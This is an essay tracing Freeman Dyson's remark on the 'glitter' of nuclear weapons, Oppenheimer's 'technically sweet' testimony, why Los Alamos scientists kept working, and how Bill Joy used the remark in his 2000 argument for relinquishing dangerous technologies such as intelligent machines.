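# Freeman Dyson on the "glitter" of nuclear weapons, and the comparison with AI research

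## What Dyson said about nuclear weapons, and what Oppenheimer said

Freeman Dyson (1923–2020) was a British-born physicist and mathematician who spent most of his career at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In a 1981 documentary, he said that nuclear weapons have a "glitter" that a scientist cannot resist, and he blamed much of the trouble that followed on what he called technical arrogance. The computer scientist Bill Joy quoted the remark in a 2000 essay on the dangers of new technologies, and people now often quote it in arguments about artificial intelligence. They often confuse it with "technically sweet", an older phrase from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer used the phrase in 1954 to make a different point about a different bomb.

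### The film and the remark

Jon Else's film *The Day After Trinity* tells the story of Oppenheimer's life. The title comes from an answer Oppenheimer gave in the 1960s, when an interviewer asked him about talks to halt the spread of nuclear weapons. He said that it was twenty years too late and that it should have been done the day after Trinity. Trinity was the code name of the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945. Else built the film largely from interviews with people who had been there, including the physicists Hans Bethe, Robert Serber and Robert Wilson, Oppenheimer's younger brother Frank, and ranchers who lived near the test site.

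Several of these witnesses try to explain why they kept going. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's transcript of *The Day After Trinity*, Wilson says he cannot understand why he did not leave when Germany surrendered in May 1945, since the surrender removed the reason most of them had come to Los Alamos. He compares himself and his colleagues to automatons. Frank Oppenheimer remembers that "nobody slowed up one little bit" and says the machinery had caught them in its trap. Dyson, who was not there, is judging other people's decisions. He says that Robert Oppenheimer made a Faustian bargain, selling his soul for knowledge and power, when he allied himself with the US Army and took its money and manpower to do physics on a grand scale. He also says that nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no to the bombing of Hiroshima.

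Near the end of *The Day after Trinity*, the narrator counts more than 1,200 nuclear explosions since 1945, the largest of them 4,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The film then cuts to Dyson. "I felt it myself," he begins, according to the corrected transcript that accompanies the film in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. He is describing "the glitter of nuclear weapons", which he says is irresistible "if you come to them as a scientist". He makes no claim about what a general or a president feels.

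Dyson then describes the attraction as the sense of holding the power "to release this energy that fuels the stars" and making it do your bidding, even to throw "a million tons of rock into the sky". The star image fits the hydrogen bomb better than the bombs of 1945, because stars and hydrogen bombs both rely on fusing light atomic nuclei, while the 1945 bombs split heavy ones. The description is also oddly innocent, since it mentions only rock and no city or enemy.

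Dyson then says that the weapons give people "an illusion of illimitable power". The illusion is in what people conclude about themselves from having released the energy, which is real. He holds this "in some ways responsible for all our troubles" and calls it technical arrogance, which overcomes people "when they see what they can do with their minds". He is now talking about people in general, and what intoxicates them is the cleverness behind the explosion rather than the explosion itself.

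Circulating versions differ a little from the film. WIST (2022), a quotation site, omits "I would say" after "all our troubles" and joins the short spoken sentences into longer ones, though the punctuation in any version is a transcriber's guess. The meaning is the same, but Dyson hedged three times in two sentences ("in some ways", "I would say", "what you might call"). Without one of those hedges and the pauses, he sounds less like he is thinking aloud and more like he is giving a final judgment.

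### What Dyson could have been confessing to

Dyson never tells the viewer when he felt the glitter of nuclear weapons, but it was not during the war. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Freeman Dyson's Interview*, recorded in 2008, he describes his job from 1943 at the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command as operations research, "a polite way of saying statistician". He worked out where German defences had brought the bombers down. He came to the United States in 1947 as Bethe's student at Cornell University, and learned about Los Alamos from its veterans.

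His own chance came in the 1950s. In Ruiz and Lartaud's documentary *Atomic Dream* (2013), Dyson recalls that he went to Los Alamos to talk about reactors, that the people there immediately told him all about the bombs, and that in about three days he knew how they worked. His son George says in the same film that Dyson did not really want to work on them but "couldn't resist" thinking of ways to make them better. Dyson used nearly the same word in 1981, but his remark was about power, while George says his father could not resist any problem.

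Project Orion matches the remark better, because it would have let Dyson make nuclear energy do his bidding with a clear conscience. The plan was to drive a spaceship with nuclear bombs, and in 1958 Dyson took leave from the Institute and moved to California for a year and a half to work on it. Oppenheimer, by then the Institute's director, thought it a waste of Dyson's time and grudgingly allowed him one year. In *Atomic Dream*, Dyson explains that the ship would have weighed 5,000 tons. Every quarter of a second or so, a mechanism like the one in a Coca-Cola machine would have delivered a bomb to a point a hundred feet below the ship. The team hired a Coca-Cola man as a consultant. Debris from each explosion would have struck a steel plate a foot thick, and shock absorbers would have turned the blows into a steady push. Getting off the ground would have taken about a thousand bombs and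 five minutes. The team flew small models on ordinary high explosive, and Dyson expected to travel on the real ship himself. In a manifesto of the time, he wrote that they had at last imagined a use for the bomb stockpiles better "than for murdering people".

Dyson's conscience was not quite so clear in practice, because Orion needed nuclear tests. He later recalled that he opposed a test ban for several years for that reason and argued about it with Bethe, who wanted one. During those years he also published *The future development of nuclear weapons* in the 1959–60 volume of *Foreign Affairs*. So his involvement with nuclear weapons went beyond a spaceship powered by them, and he also thought about how to improve bombs.

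Dyson had changed his mind by 1963. In *Atomic Dream* he gives two reasons. He had visited Jackass Flat, a silent and beautiful stretch of the Nevada test site, and asked himself whether his team was really going to turn it into a radioactive dump. He had also seen that the total number of bomb tests was doubling about every three years. Orion would have produced perhaps one per cent as much fallout as the military, which had once seemed a good excuse. He testified in favour of the treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, knowing that it would end Orion, and said half a century later that he did not regret it. In a recorded reminiscence, *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*, he calls this his final point of decision.

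This history counts against taking "irresistible" literally, because Dyson did resist after several years, choosing the ban while he still wanted the spaceship. It would be fairer to read the word as his description of how the attraction felt, though he had also let it shape his politics for a while.

### Oppenheimer's "technically sweet"

Oppenheimer's phrase comes from a secret hearing in the spring of 1954, at which the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, examined whether he was a security risk. One charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The government published the transcript that year with cuts and has since released all of it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* recounts.

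The charge went back to 1949. After the first Soviet atomic test, the commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to commit major resources to a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The committee advised against it, but President Truman overruled the advice on 31 January 1950, according to the web history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Nobody yet had a design that worked. The idea was to use the heat of a fission bomb to ignite fusion fuel, but calculations kept suggesting that the reaction would die out. Early in 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that used radiation from the fission bomb to compress a separate fusion stage before igniting it. The first full test, in November 1952, vaporized a Pacific island.

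On 13 April 1954 Oppenheimer told the hearing board that when people see something technically sweet, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. He said it had been that way with the atomic bomb. He doubted that his committee would have written the same report in 1949 had it known what physicists knew by early 1951. Three days later he compared the two years again. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing", so one could also argue against wanting it. The 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left only the military, political and human problem of what to do with the weapon.

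This is hard to reconcile with what Oppenheimer had said just before he first used the phrase. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), pages that the 1954 edition left out, he insists that the committee had not based its advice on feasibility. The committee had reported a better than even chance that a determined effort would produce the weapon within five years. Two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, had called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Oppenheimer had signed a milder statement, but he summed up the objection as "that we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". If the objection was to the weapon itself, a better way of making it should not have changed the committee's advice.

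One explanation is that the physics became so good that Oppenheimer's scruples no longer restrained him. He generalized the point to the atomic bomb, which lends this some support. But he also told the board that a judgement of this kind has to weigh "how good the thing is, what the enemy is likely to do", and how far the step is inevitable anyway. On that view, the 1951 design mattered because it showed that the bomb could be built. The Soviet Union could then build one too, so American restraint would achieve much less. Both the appeal of the physics and this reasoning probably played a part. Oppenheimer was also defending himself against the charge of having obstructed the hydrogen bomb, and it helped him to describe a design so good that it had ended the argument.

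### Sweetness, glitter and arrogance

"Technical sweetness" is Oppenheimer's idea, not Dyson's, and nothing in Dyson's glitter remark is about elegant design. Oppenheimer's words and the two parts of Dyson's remark describe three things that can occur separately.

A design is sweet when it solves a hard problem so neatly that experts stop arguing about whether it will work. Glitter is the attraction a person feels towards power, and it depends on what the device can do. Arrogance is the mistake of thinking that because one's mind has just achieved something, one can also control what comes next.

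TRIGA, a small research reactor that Dyson helped to design in the 1950s, shows the difference between sweetness and glitter. Teller inspired the team that designed it. As the fuel heats up, it damps the chain reaction faster than any operator could act, so the reactor's safety does not depend on its staff. In the 2006 interview *Tim Nunan and Freeman Dyson*, Dyson said that working on the reactor and then on the spaceship had been exhilarating, and that the reactor had "never given any trouble". The engineering was very sweet, but TRIGA lacked glitter because a reactor whose chief merit is that it limits its own chain reaction gives nobody an illusion of unlimited power.

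Oppenheimer described the 1949 design for the Super as tortured, but the weapon was expected to have no upper limit on its destructive power, and Teller had been pressing for it since the war years. People cannot have been drawn to it then by the beauty of the solution, because no one had found a solution yet.

People can also be overconfident about technology that has no glitter. In the 2008 interview Dyson describes Window, a British device from 1943 made of paper strips with aluminium on one side, cut to the right length to jam German radar. It was cheap and very clever, and on the first night Bomber Command lost twelve aircraft instead of the usual twenty-five or thirty. Within a week the Germans had reorganized their night fighters and the advantage was gone. Dyson thought it was typical that someone has a clever idea "which everyone thinks is going to win the war", and the other side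 turns out to be clever as well. He did not call this technical arrogance, but it is the same error on a small scale.

The person doing the work has more trouble telling the three apart. Nunan asked Dyson whether he saw a moral distinction between having fun with an atomic bomb and having fun with a reactor. Dyson said he always had, but he did not blame the Los Alamos scientists, because he might easily have been one of them. "But clearly there should have been a difference," he added. "And there wasn't."

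## Dyson's explanations of why scientists built and kept building the bomb

A year after the film, Dyson gave three Tanner Lectures on Human Values at Oxford, about nuclear weapons. In *Bombs and Poetry* (1982), he asks why war has always been "so damnably attractive", and he uses Oppenheimer as an example of how people "get hooked on weaponry". He never uses the word "glitter" there, but he borrows the phrase "technically sweet" once, to say that both scientists and politicians have sinned by pursuing such weapons. Most of his explanation is about politics, character and obedience, and surprisingly little is about physics.

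Dyson was already turning the lectures into a book. *Weapons and Hope* came out in 1984, first as a four-part series in *The New Yorker*, as Reason's *Learning to Live with the Bomb* notes. Dyson divides people into warriors and victims. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel's review, *How should we rethink nuclear weapons policy?* (1984), warriors think analytically and abstractly about subjects such as deterrence, so most arms-control experts count as warriors. Victims react emotionally to the horrors they expect. Dyson wanted to explain each group to the other, and he thought he could because he belonged partly to both. He had worked for Bomber Command and advised the Pentagon, but he also went to peace meetings.

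Dyson proposed non-nuclear defence. Accurate conventional missiles would replace nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Defences against nuclear missiles would come later, once the nuclear powers had cut their arsenals drastically and each feared that another was hiding a few bombs.

The book won the National Book Critics Circle Award, according to the author note on Google Play's *Freeman Dyson* page, but reviewers disagreed about it. *Stepping Back From the Brink*, in The Harvard Crimson, called it rambling but said it might still be a true step towards a world without nuclear weapons. Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser on defence in Britain, called Dyson "a romantic—even a fantasist" in The New York Review of Books and listed errors of fact, including a state visit by Margaret Thatcher to Leonid Brezhnev that never took place. Von Hippel admired the chapters on what draws people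 to weapons and war, but complained that Dyson said almost nothing about JASON, the group of scientists through which he had advised the Defense Department for two decades. The omission is awkward because Dyson explains at length why other scientists worked on weapons, though he had much better evidence about himself and his friends.

### Freedom, discipline and pleasure

Dyson says in the lectures that people went to Los Alamos to fight for freedom. He compares them to the young men who died in the Spanish Civil War and those who took up arms against Hitler in Yugoslavia. Such causes had appealed to him as a boy. In 1938 his chemistry teacher spent an hour of class reading aloud "The Nabara", a long poem by Cecil Day Lewis about fifty-two fishermen who fought one of Franco's warships and lost. Witnesses in the film agree with Dyson about the motive. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting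 transcript, Bethe says that Oppenheimer led the work because he thought it necessary to save Western civilization, and Wilson remembers a "patriotic fever".

Dyson suggests a more personal link for Oppenheimer. Kitty Oppenheimer had earlier been married to Joe Dallet, a rich man's son who became a communist and died fighting in Spain in 1937. Dallet's friends told Kitty how thoroughly he had drilled his men and how he loved his machine guns, and Dyson thinks she carried that image into her marriage to Oppenheimer. "From Joe's guns it was a short step to Robert's bombs," he writes. This is a guess, as Dyson cites no letter or remark in which Oppenheimer makes the connection.

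Dyson has more evidence for his next explanation, discipline. In 1932 Oppenheimer, then twenty-seven, wrote to his brother Frank that everything that evokes discipline deserves "profound gratitude", because people can gain a little detachment and know peace only through discipline. His examples included study, hardship and war. Dyson was shocked that Oppenheimer wrote about war without irony, when the poets of the trenches had taught most of his generation to loathe it. He thinks the letter helps explain how a bohemian professor became the driving force of Los Alamos eleven years later, though he admits that Oppenheimer showed Frank only one side of himself.

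In February 1943 Oppenheimer explained to Rabi, who opposed working for the army, why he was willing to do so. He said he would have taken a different stand if he had thought the project was "the culmination of three centuries of physics", but he saw it mainly as the development of a weapon in wartime. This is hard to reconcile with Dyson's claim in the film that Oppenheimer allied himself with the army to do physics on a grand scale. Oppenheimer was arguing from duty, though he may have chosen that argument to suit Rabi.

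Late in 1944 a naval officer at the laboratory, Captain Parsons, complained that some of the civilians cared more about experiments than about weapons. Oppenheimer forwarded the complaint to General Leslie Groves, the army officer in command of the bomb project, with a letter that Dyson dates to 4 October. Oppenheimer agreed that it was a fallacy to regard a test as the culmination of the work. The laboratory had "a directive to produce weapons", he wrote, and would adhere to it rigorously. Dyson concludes that Oppenheimer had subordinated both his own judgement and his colleagues' to military authority, and that this is why they did not pause. But the letter shows only what Oppenheimer, as director, promised Groves, and Parsons's complaint suggests that some of the laboratory's staff felt no such obligation.

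Dyson had given another explanation in his autobiography, *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), where he discusses Oppenheimer's remark, made in a lecture about two years after the war, that the physicists had known sin. Many Los Alamos veterans were furious. As Dyson recalls in the film's corrected transcript at the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, they said they had done an honest piece of technical work to win the war and were no guiltier than anyone else who built weapons. In the book, Dyson answers that they "did not just build the bomb, they enjoyed building it".

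Dyson defended the passage in 2008, when an interviewer for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History read it back to him. He granted that the veterans had a point, since they were working for a good cause like other soldiers. But he said the soldiers were suffering while the scientists were having the best time of their lives, and he thought Oppenheimer was right to see some sin in that. He made an exception for Richard Feynman, whose wife was dying of tuberculosis during those years.

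This pleasure is different from glitter because people can have it without a bomb. According to Dyson, the veterans remembered working together towards a clear goal without competing for personal credit. This explains why people stayed better than it explains why they came. In the same interview, he says that a visit to Google reminded him of Los Alamos, because the people there were having fun and changing the world.

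Dyson also changed his mind about the decision to drop the bomb. In the film he had said that nobody had the courage or the foresight to refuse. By 2008 he thought President Truman's choice was justified, given what Truman knew. Truman believed he had to choose between the bomb and an invasion in which the United States might lose a million soldiers. Dyson had recently come to think that the Soviet declaration of war, rather than the bomb, made Japan surrender, but Truman could not have known that. Dyson also spoke of a tremendous "bureaucratic inertia". American bombers had been destroying Japanese cities for months, and a president who left a finished bomb unused might have faced impeachment. On this account, refusing would have taken unusual courage, so the failure to refuse is weaker evidence of a fault in the people involved.

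### Why the work went on after Germany's defeat

Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, about ten weeks before the Trinity test. The Germans had practically abandoned their project as early as 1942, according to *The Early Days of Pugwash*, an article in *Physics Today*, but the American work did not slow down after Hitler's defeat.

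Dyson's explanations imply different times at which scientists would have stopped. Those fighting for freedom against Hitler would have stopped when Germany surrendered in May 1945, or found another enemy. Disciplined people would have continued until their orders changed, which never happened. Those who enjoyed the company had no reason to leave before the team broke up. Scientists who felt the glitter of the bomb should have felt it most after the test, when they had seen its power. Plain curiosity, which Dyson does not treat separately in his account of Los Alamos, would have kept people working until the test.

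The most useful testimony comes from Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, in his essay *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). In an extract, *Rotblat Account*, he lists the reasons colleagues gave him for staying. The most frequent was "pure and simple scientific curiosity", the urge to find out whether the calculations were right. These scientists wanted to leave the debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat counts all of these people as a minority with a social conscience. He says most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

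Rotblat drew this list partly from conversations long after the war, and he was not at Los Alamos in May 1945. Still, it supports some of Dyson's explanations more than others. The majority who let others decide resemble the obedient scientists of Dyson's lectures, although Rotblat describes indifference where Dyson describes a noble submission to duty. The curious scientists wanted to know whether they had got the physics right, which is closer to Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" than to Dyson's glitter. Nobody on the list mentions power, so the list doesn't support the glitter explanation, but it is only weak evidence against it because people seldom admit to enjoying power.

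Wilson's memories show that the original motive for building the bomb did not settle whether to keep building it. In a collection of quotations, Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), he says he thought they were fighting the Nazis, "not the Japanese particularly", and recalls "a pretty intense discussion" of why they were still making a bomb when the war was virtually won. Dyson was therefore too severe when he wrote that only one man paused, since some of them did ask the question before going back to work. Frank Oppenheimer says in the film that it might have been good to stop after Germany's surrender, though he cannot feel that he should have refused the work in the first place.

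Their reactions to Hiroshima were mixed too. Bethe remembered feeling fulfilment first, then shock, and then thinking that it should not happen again. Wilson felt physically ill, gave up his security clearance and never worked on bombs again. Any glitter the weapon may have had for him was gone once he saw what it did to a city.

### Joseph Rotblat's departure

In *Bombs and Poetry*, Dyson says that Rotblat was the one man who paused, and that he resigned and left Los Alamos on 9 May 1945, the day the war in Europe ended. Rotblat actually left more than four months earlier. He decided to go in late 1944 and sailed for Britain that Christmas Eve.

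Rotblat was reluctant to work on the bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he describes the months he spent in 1939 debating whether to do it. He decided that if Hitler might get a bomb, the Allies needed one to deter him from using it. He started experiments in Liverpool under James Chadwick, who later led the British team. In January 1944 he reached Los Alamos, where he measured the gamma rays emitted when uranium splits.

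Two months later Groves came to dinner at Chadwick's house and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was stunned, because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. He also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who came to his room in the mornings to listen to the BBC news and worried about a nuclear arms race after the war. Then in October 1944 Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence, the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat made up his mind. The historian Martin Sherwin, who interviewed him, doubted that anyone at Los Alamos could have known so early, but Rotblat was sure of the date because he had based his decision on the news.

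Security officers then produced a thick file in which they accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of the file was invented, and they let him leave on condition that he told nobody why. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

The correct date changes Dyson's argument, which has everyone at Los Alamos hearing the same news on the same day and only Rotblat acting on it. Rotblat acted months earlier, on information that most of his colleagues did not have, so their staying on in December 1944 tells us little about their consciences. May 1945 is a fairer test, and the result is worse than Dyson thought, because it seems that nobody resigned over Germany's surrender. Holdren's *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, describes Rotblat as the only scientist who left the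 project on moral grounds, and by May he had been gone for months.

The true story also involves secrecy, which Dyson leaves out of his explanation. Rotblat's colleagues gave him a farewell party without knowing why he was going, so his example could not prompt anyone else to leave. But the story also supports Dyson's explanation, because Rotblat, the one man who left, answered to Chadwick rather than Oppenheimer and so was outside the chain of command that Dyson blames for keeping the others at work. This is only one case, though, and Rotblat himself gave a different reason, which was that he felt a special responsibility because he had started the work in Liverpool on his own initiative.

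Forty years after leaving, he wrote that if a similar situation arose, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way."

### Why Dyson thought fear was not enough

Dyson expected most people to behave in the same way. He says in the lectures that young men of spirit put their fears aside and join the parade when the trumpets sound and the cause seems just. The generation that grew up after the First World War met people it had widowed or disabled every day and dreaded another war, yet went to war again. Thousands of soldiers in the First World War, including one of his uncles, died because they could not resist looking out of the trench to see what was happening. He concludes that pride, anger, impatience and even curiosity are stronger passions than fear, so frightening people is not enough to abolish nuclear weapons.

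Dyson's remedy is to persuade soldiers that they cannot decently fight with nuclear weapons. "We need captains and generals against nuclear war," he writes. In the 2008 interview he pointed to chemical weapons, which had disgusted soldiers in the First World War, and said that nobody used them in the Second. The armies in Europe mostly did hold back, but Japan used poison gas in China. He gave much of the credit to a treaty that made chemical weapons illegal, so it is hard to tell how much the soldiers' self-respect contributed.

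Dyson says soldiers also need sound doctrine, meaning plans that account for what nuclear weapons cannot do. He mocks a 1963 US Army field manual that provides forms for counting fired and unfired warheads. Its section on nuclear safety reads, in full, "Enemy duds are reported to the next higher headquarters." The computer simulations he had seen of nuclear battles always ended in chaos.

The Davy Crockett, a nuclear mortar with a small warhead, is an example of what he hoped for. The army meant to send it around the countryside in jeeps. Officers realized that they could not keep such scattered weapons secure or be certain that nobody would fire one without permission, so the army shipped them home. No treaty required the withdrawal, and Dyson thought it reduced the risk of war without doing political harm. He wanted nuclear artillery shells to be withdrawn next. In 2008 he reported that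 President George H. W. Bush had withdrawn the army's remaining nuclear weapons and those on surface ships in about 1991, and that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had followed within days. But Bush made this decision when the two countries were on friendly terms, and Dyson does not claim that officers had demanded it.

Zuckerman's experience suggests that the proposed remedy, better doctrine, may come too late to stop a weapon. He had repeatedly heard a Pentagon scientist promote the Davy Crockett as a weapon that would win wars. He wrote that in his twenty years of such work, the weapons came first and people invented the doctrine afterwards. In 1950, for example, American officials asked him to help study what small nuclear weapons would do to troops, when there was no military requirement for nuclear shells or mines. Gershon Silins, a reader who defended Dyson in a letter to The New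 York Review of Books, replied that people can control the technology and politics around nuclear weapons, and so can decide which ones to develop and deploy.

Dyson's choice of soldiers makes sense if scientists mostly do what the military asks, as he thought they had at Los Alamos. It is much less useful for dealing with a scientist who offers the military a weapon nobody has requested. For that case, the lectures only advise choosing the end before the means. Dyson applied this advice to missile defence, which he admitted was "not technically sweet" but thought worth pursuing on moral grounds. He accused experts who dismissed it as hopeless of "a terrible arrogance", because nobody can foresee what the world will be like even ten years ahead.

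## How the remark entered the debate over AI, and Dyson's reply

Bill Joy was a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He had earlier written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine Wired, Joy (2000) warned that genetics, nanotechnology (building machines out of single atoms and molecules) and robotics might lead to human extinction. By robotics he chiefly meant intelligent machines.

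Joy's worry began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Joy had taken such talk for science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil. He came to expect computers with human-level power by about 2030 and realized that his own work might help build the technology that replaced his species. A friend, the computer designer Danny Hillis, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, but this did not reassure him.

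### The work the quotation does in Joy's essay

Joy thought his colleagues should have learned from the atomic bomb. He was struck by how naturally the project continued after its original reason had gone. He writes that shortly after Germany's surrender, Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the United Nations, which was about to be founded, ought to know about atomic weapons. Joy finds this reason strange and suspects that momentum mattered more, with the Trinity test so close. He traces the history through the failure of international control to the hydrogen bomb, then quotes Dyson's remark about glitter and technical arrogance as a summary of the attitudes that led there. His next paragraph, which begins "Now, as then", is about the technologists of 2000.

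Joy uses the quotation to link the physicists of 1945 with the technologists of 2000. Fear of Hitler could not explain the later work because, as Joy says, nobody was now fighting an enemy that threatened civilization. But if something in scientists themselves had made the physicists continue, it could also influence people at a computer company in peacetime. To use the remark this way, Joy has to generalize it, presenting what began as Dyson's own feeling as a diagnosis of a profession. Joy then weakens the parallel by adding that great financial rewards and global competition were driving the work this time.

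Joy's best evidence that computing has an attraction of this kind is his own experience. As a student he discovered that he could use a computer to check at once whether his ideas were correct, which he found "very seductive". At Berkeley in the 1970s he often stayed up all night programming. In his most ecstatic moments he felt that the software was already in the machine and he was releasing it, as Michelangelo released statues from the stone. The pleasure he describes is closer to Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" than to Dyson's glitter, because it comes from the solution and Joy mentions no sense of power over anything outside the machine. He also says that he never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

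The second half of Dyson's remark suits Joy's argument better. After a career spent trying to make software reliable, Joy thought that engineers tend to overestimate their ability to design things. His grandmother, a nurse who distrusted unnecessary antibiotics, would probably have thought it arrogant to design a "replacement species" when people have so much trouble making simple things work. But Joy was still under the spell himself, and was up late again finishing the essay at almost six in the morning.

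### How the new technologies differed from the bomb

Joy lists differences between the new technologies and the bomb, and most of them make the new dangers harder to contain. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a nanomachine might copy itself and get out of control. Building a bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies might not need rare materials or large facilities, so a small group or even one person could use them to kill on a huge scale, which Joy called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, whereas corporations were developing the new technologies for profit, and nobody could clearly separate the commercial uses from the military ones. Inspectors could also detect nuclear tests by their radioactivity.

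These differences lead Joy to relinquishment, his proposal to give up research judged too dangerous to pursue. If knowledge is enough to do the damage, guarding materials will not prevent it. He did not trust defences either. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system of nanomachines to protect living things from dangerous ones, and Joy feared that it would attack the living things. That left stopping earlier, by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". In an article for The Washington Post he listed five first steps:

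- Scientists, technologists and corporate leaders would take an oath not to work on weapons of mass destruction, or on anything that could become one.
- An international body would examine the dangers and ethics of new technology in public.
- Stricter liability would make companies insure themselves against the consequences of their work.
- International control would cover knowledge and technologies judged too dangerous to sell.
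- Researchers would relinquish whatever was so dangerous that it had better never exist.

For AI, Joy's point about materials now looks only partly right. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of writing that compares the two technologies, lists differences similar to his, including that AI is software while nuclear weapons require physical materials, and that private companies develop AI while states controlled nuclear technology early on. But some of the researchers it covers conclude that governments could control computing hardware more easily than they could monitor what AI systems can do. Training the most capable models takes vast numbers of specialized chips, so an individual cannot build such a model alone, though many people can use it afterwards.

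The differences also limit what Dyson's remark can explain. Glitter is a reason somebody might build a dangerous technology, but the "extreme individuals" Joy feared would mostly use what others had built, out of malice or grievance.

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that Joy had looked too narrowly at technologies and their inventors and so could not see what might slow them down. They pointed to genetically modified crops, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s but then met regulators in Europe, protesters in India and boycotts in Asia. One company earned less than a million dollars from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and dealing with the contaminated crops was costing it hundreds of millions. Brown and Duguid also thought society had more time to respond to computers than to the bomb, because computers had taken decades to get from the laboratory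 into the home, whereas the bomb had emerged suddenly from secrecy.

This is a fair criticism of a plan that relied heavily on the conscience of individual scientists. But the crops ran into trouble largely because many consumers did not want them, and consumer resistance would do little to slow a technology that people enjoy using. Brown and Duguid also listed computers that handle ordinary language among the inventions that are always expected soon but never arrive, and such computers now exist.

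### The debate at Davos

In January 2001 the World Economic Forum, an annual meeting of mostly business leaders and officials in Davos, Switzerland, invited Joy and Dyson to debate whether technology was out of control. Dyson published his side two years later in The New York Review of Books, as part of a review of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's thriller about tiny robots that escape from a company and reproduce. He says he was asked to take an extreme "libertarian" position to make the debate interesting, while Joy took an extreme "precautionary" one.

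Dyson defines the precautionary view as forbidding any action that increases the risk of a major disaster, whatever its benefits. On the libertarian view, people weigh risks against benefits and costs, including the loss of freedom. The precautionary label is a little unfair to Joy, who wrote that golden rice, which is engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care.

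Dyson agreed that the dangers were real, and in the review he wrote that biotechnology is as dangerous in the twenty-first century as nuclear technology was in the twentieth. But he rejected the remedy. He took Joy's last two proposals, international control of knowledge and relinquishment, to mean censorship of scientific inquiry. He did not mention that Joy had quoted Dyson's words about glitter to support his case.

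Dyson's main evidence was the moratorium on gene-splicing. In the 1970s biologists learned to stick pieces of DNA together, which created an obvious danger that someone would put the gene for a deadly toxin into a common bacterium. Two leading biologists, Maxine Singer and Paul Berg, called for a halt. By Dyson's account, their colleagues worldwide stopped such experiments for ten months while two international conferences worked out guidelines. The guidelines set levels of physical and biological containment according to the risk and forbade the most dangerous experiments. Dyson says that biologists adopted them voluntarily and that no serious health hazard had come from the experiments in twenty-five years.

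The biologists' moratorium is hard to use as evidence against relinquishment, because it was a case of relinquishment. The biologists stopped a whole line of research for ten months before it had hurt anyone, and they did not resume some of it. Dyson could answer that they chose this themselves and no authority censored them. But Joy's first proposal was an oath, which scientists would also take by choice. Dyson and Joy's real disagreement was about what to do when some scientists will not stop, and a moratorium that everyone accepted provides little evidence about that.

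Both men used the end of the American biological weapons programme to support their arguments. Joy used it as his model of relinquishment and cited a talk on the subject by the biologist Matthew Meselson, so Dyson was only partly right to complain that Joy had ignored the biologists' record. In Dyson's account, Meselson was a neighbour and friend of Henry Kissinger, who became President Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson persuaded Kissinger that the weapons endangered the United States more than any enemy, because the country would hardly ever want to use them and terrorists might get hold of some. Kissinger persuaded Nixon, who announced in 1969 that the United States would destroy its stockpile without waiting for a treaty. An international convention followed in 1972, which the Soviet Union signed but violated on a large scale until 1991. Dyson still thought the convention made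 the world safer, since it gives governments legal grounds to act when they discover a weapons programme.

The example supports Dyson in one respect. Nixon renounced biological weapons while biologists went on studying disease, which shows that a country can give up weapons without giving up the knowledge behind them. Joy argued that the new technologies would remove this gap between knowing and being able to destroy. If he was right, the precedent offers little reassurance. By Meselson's argument, the United States also gave up little, since the weapons were of little use to it. Joy recognized that technologies with large commercial rewards would be much harder to relinquish.

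Dyson finally cites the poet John Milton, who argued in *Areopagitica* (1644) that Parliament should let people print without a licence. Dyson compares the old fear that books would corrupt souls with the modern fear that microbes will infect bodies, and asks readers to replace the word "book" with "experiment". He grants that Parliament's fear was reasonable, because people were killing one another over religious doctrine. (He says England had just emerged from its civil war, but the war was still going on, which if anything helps his argument.) Milton accepted that the law might punish a book, but only after it had done harm. He also warned that vice and virtue come from the same material, so a censor who removes vice also removes virtue.

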